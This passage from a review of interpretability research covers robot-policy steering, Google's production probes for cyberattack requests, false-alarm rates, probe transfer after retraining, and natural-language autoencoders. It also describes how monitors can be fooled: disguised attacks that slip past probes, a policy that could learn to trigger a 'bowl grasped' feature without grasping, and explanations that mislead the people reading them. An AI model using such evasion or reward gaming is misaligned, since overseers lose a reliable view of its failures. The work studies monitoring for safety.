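Block features worked better, but an average of 2.5 sparse features still overrode an explicit instruction in 53 of 60 trials. The experiments in the previous section, by contrast, changed a policy's target only when the policy had no meaningful instruction to follow.

The researchers made the edit at an early layer and only at the noun's position, so it was close to changing the word itself. It shows that the policy gets its target from that position and that a few features can control the target. Unlike those of Jiang and colleagues, the scenes also didn't set the instruction against a strong habit. In scenes that do, the policy might ignore the edited noun just as it ignored the original one.

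In a separate test, the researchers measured how far an edit changed the first planned movement in new scenes, compared with swapping in the activations from a run with the other target. The last two columns count directions, with three for each block feature:

| Where the edit was made | Effect, sparse | Effect, block | Directions, sparse | Directions, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 81.9% | 83.8% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
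| Camera image | 97.3% | 84.6% | 36.3 | 61.2 |
| Position that outputs the action | 98.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 3 |

Block features seem to need fewer edits than sparse features for the noun and the image because the paper counts features. They need more in all three places if we count directions instead. If their advantage comes from matching the shape of the network's variables, block features should also do better than sparse features with the same total number of directions. These steering results don't settle whether they do, and sparse features were clearly better on the camera image.

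The researchers also used the training data to test a block feature that was active when π0.5 recovered from a failed grasp. They retrained the policy without the training signal from moments when the feature was active, which made up 1.38 percent of the total. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained policy took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the unmodified policy. The paper's text gives 14.3 and 1.9 seconds instead, which show the same pattern. Policies retrained with the omitted moments chosen in other ways took 3.5 to 5.7 seconds. The policy retrained without the feature's moments still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

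The feature was evidently good at finding recoveries in the training data. That would be useful to someone trying to change the policy's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the feature to choose its actions.

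## What would it take to run such a monitor in deployment?

A monitor can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with the directions the monitor reads. In deployment, it has to work on unfamiliar inputs, raise few enough false alarms for people to check, and keep working after developers retrain the policy. Probes are further along than sparse autoencoders, since Google already runs them on Gemini, its main language model.

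### What Google's probes required

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on different kinds of input. Some test prompts buried a harmful request in up to about a million tokens of computer code. In others, a language model had disguised the attack as part of a story.

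| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because harmless tokens far outnumber those in the attack. Suppose 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score +10 each and the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a longer prompt then has more harmless tokens that could trigger a false alarm.

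The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The neural network means it is no longer a linear probe, but it still reads full activations without a dictionary. Training another probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

Sparse features could have the same trouble with long inputs. A feature that turns on by mistake once in 100,000 tokens will do so about nine times in a 900,000-token prompt. Monitors on robots may have a similar problem. A robot that works an eight-hour shift at 20 steps per second takes 576,000 steps, while researchers have mostly tested monitors on rollouts of a few hundred.

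Kramár and colleagues set the alarm threshold by giving one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic the same weight as ten points of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using Flash for every prompt, although the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

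These probes monitor what a user asks for, which is more like decoding a robot's instruction than its goal. The study didn't test whether they could detect a model starting to misbehave partway through a task.

### How many alarms would be real?

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails:

share of alarms that are real = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·a)

Here p is the share of episodes that fail, c is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and a is the false alarm rate. In simulation with π0.5, the dense monitor that Ahmed and colleagues tested caught 95 percent of failures with a 6 percent false alarm rate, while MIND's named features caught 99 percent with a 3 percent rate. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes and fails in 20 of them:

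| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 19 | 59 | 24% |
| Named features | 20 | 29 | 40% |

If failures were rare, most alarms from either monitor would be false. With 2 failures in 1,000 episodes, only about 3 percent of the dense monitor's alarms and 6 percent of MIND's would be real. Those shares would be about 87 and 93 percent at the 30 percent failure rate in the experiment, where the researchers displaced and rotated objects to make π0.5 fail.

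Halving the false alarms would save an operator a lot of work, but the evidence for it is thin, since the test was small.

A cascade like Google's could help more than switching monitors. The first monitor could pass its alarms to a slower one that analyzes the video, such as Robometer. If the second monitor kept 90 percent of the real alarms and dismissed 90 percent of the false ones, the dense monitor's 78 alarms would shrink to about 23, of which 17 would be real. These figures are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both monitors made the same mistakes.

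### Labels, computation and what to do after an alarm

A probe needs labels for one property, and sometimes these require no manual labeling. The progress probe's labels, for example, come from counting steps. MIND needs failure labels and a label for every concept in every frame. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues generated the concept labels automatically from the arm's joint positions, sensors in the hand and the outlines of objects in camera images. They checked 30 demonstrations by hand and found no errors.

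If a system can already tell from sensors and images whether the hand is holding the lid, and runs fast enough, an operator could use it to monitor the grip directly. Named features would then add only information about what the policy represents, for example when it represents the lid as held while the hand is empty.

Running a dictionary takes more computation than running a linear probe, but the difference needn't matter much. For π0.5's vision-language model, MIND's encoder computes 8,192 weighted sums at each position, while a linear probe computes one. In MIND's design, each feature's strength is computed independently of the others, so after training an operator could compute only the named features. This wouldn't work with a TopK dictionary, which has to compare all the features to find the strongest.

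The most immediate use of an alarm is to stop the arm. On the real robot's stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. Its alarms came at about the time the attempt began to go wrong, a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. An alarm that early might prevent damage, even without an explanation.

An explanation could also help the operator decide what to do next. If the gripper closed too early, retrying might be enough, but if the policy misjudged the bowl's position, someone may need to check the camera. MIND's diagnoses are wrong too often for an operator to rely on them for this. Its lists of concepts may be more useful afterwards. If 20 of MIND's 29 false alarms had the same concept at the top of the list, the operator could look for a common cause and add examples of that situation to the training data. With a dense monitor, someone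 would have to find the pattern by watching the recordings.

### After the policy is retrained

A monitor trained on one version of a policy may not work well on the next. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base language models. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model.

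The probes' AUROC changed very little from the base models, where it was between 0.878 and 0.931. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On prompts from a different source, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes did well even though the activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and found that distillation had rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees. Suppose a 30-degree rotation turned the direction from (1, 0) into (0.87, 0.5). A probe with w = (1, 0) doesn't use the second number, so it would keep about 87 percent of the separation between harmless and harmful prompts. The real probes kept 88 to 98 percent, more than expected from their angles.

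At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed this increase in false alarms.

All of these probes detected a property of the prompt. A probe for a robot's target or next movement might transfer less well, especially if retraining changes how the policy moves.

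Tsatsos also summarises similar tests of dictionaries. Kissane and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to rebuild the chat version's activations. The chat model kept 98.85 percent of its performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01 percent when they used a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary rebuilt the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues tested three model families and found that base dictionaries were 7 to 8 percent worse at rebuilding chat activations. The features remained relevant but were active in different patterns.

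Those changes in activity could be a bigger problem for MIND than the reconstruction error, because MIND names features by when they are active. After each update, an operator would have to retest the names on new rollouts labeled with concepts. A probe would need new examples of only one property.

A fixed dictionary could help decide which names to check first. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes running each saved version of a model through the same dictionary and computing, for every feature,

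drift = average strength after training − average strength before

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training a language model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. If robot policies behave similarly, an operator could start by rechecking the labels of the features that drifted most. A feature with zero drift can still need a new label, though, if it is active as often as before but on different events.

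Large drift is also ambiguous. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that when the dictionary stays fixed, any change in its features reflects a real change in the model. That is correct, but the drift alone doesn't show what changed in the model. If the average strength of the "gripper near the bowl" feature fell from 0.30 to 0.05, the policy might have stopped representing nearness, or it might now represent nearness along another direction.

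### When the monitor becomes a target

Besides using a monitor to raise alarms, developers may be tempted to have the robot choose whichever movement gets the best score, or to reward the policy for high scores during training. Errors in the score then matter more, because both uses favour anything that raises the score, whether or not the robot does better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

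*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study, tested sparse autoencoder features on Octo-Base, a robot policy, in simulation. The features tracked tasks and their phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. Without retraining the policy, the study turned these features into a reward, generated several candidate movements at a time, and had the robot carry out the one with the highest reward.

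The reward rose well above that of randomly chosen movements, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, compared with all four for the unmodified policy.

Four episodes are far too few to measure a success rate. If the five successes had fallen at random among the eight episodes, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in seven. It is also unclear whether the reward did any harm. Choosing movements at random and choosing them with random features each succeeded in one of four episodes, while the researchers' own sampling procedure, with no choice between candidates, succeeded in three. The drop may therefore come from the way the researchers switched between candidates. Still, the experiment shows that a much higher reward can bring no visible benefit.

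Training on the reward could cause more trouble than choosing between movements, because training changes the network and can change the activations the monitor reads. A policy could learn to turn on the "bowl grasped" feature without grasping the bowl, which would make the monitor useless as an alarm. A probe's score would have the same weakness.

People outside the laboratory can also optimise against a monitor. Google's selected probe missed 8.6 percent of plain attacks and 42.5 percent of those disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to write better disguises. The scoring counted a missing response as a success, so the search sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. They don't claim their probes can withstand a determined attacker.

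A developer can limit the problem by keeping at least one monitor out of training and action selection. If the policy's scores improve on the monitor used as a reward but not on the separate one, that would be a warning sign.

### Putting activations into words

A newer method describes activations in ordinary English, without labels or a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work together:

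1. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description.
2. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original.

Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. After training, the rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original activations.

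Anthropic used the method to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in another language. Probably nobody would have trained a probe for this problem in advance.

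However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighbouring positions.

More training doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A modified training method slowed the increase in unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training could worsen results on some of their auditing tests.

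A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Denamganaï (2026) proves this with a relabelling argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "milk" for butter and "butter" for milk, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap. The reconstructed activations would be exactly as accurate as before, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong about the target every time.

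Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. A reader given descriptions of the wrong conversations would score 0 percent, and a perfect ranking would score 100 percent. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored 92 to 100 percent. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

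Another test is closer to monitoring a policy. The researcher gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then ran them again without it to find out whether the hint had caused their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the descriptions, though more readable, never mentioned the hint.

These autoencoders also take a lot of compute to run, because the verbalizer is a full-sized language model that generates a whole passage about each activation. They are therefore better suited to investigating an alarm than to checking every step of a robot's movement. They would also be hard to apply to π0.5's action expert, because a verbalizer copied from a network that outputs movements can't generate descriptions.

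### What the laboratories did in 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a broader move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems. Its work on production probes followed a month later.

Anthropic was still publishing research on sparse autoencoders in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* included preliminary work on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. The October edition was about another method, the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to find the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

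On 3 December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from long-term work on decomposing networks into understandable parts to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

Some researchers question whether a dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons in modern networks are understandable and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text, without a dictionary or labelled examples. The neurons generally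 did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

Robot policies may be a harder case for this approach. No neurons in OpenVLA passed MIND's naming rule. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found that neurons captured only one of the decisions tied to a particular step of the upcoming movement, while the dictionary captured six.
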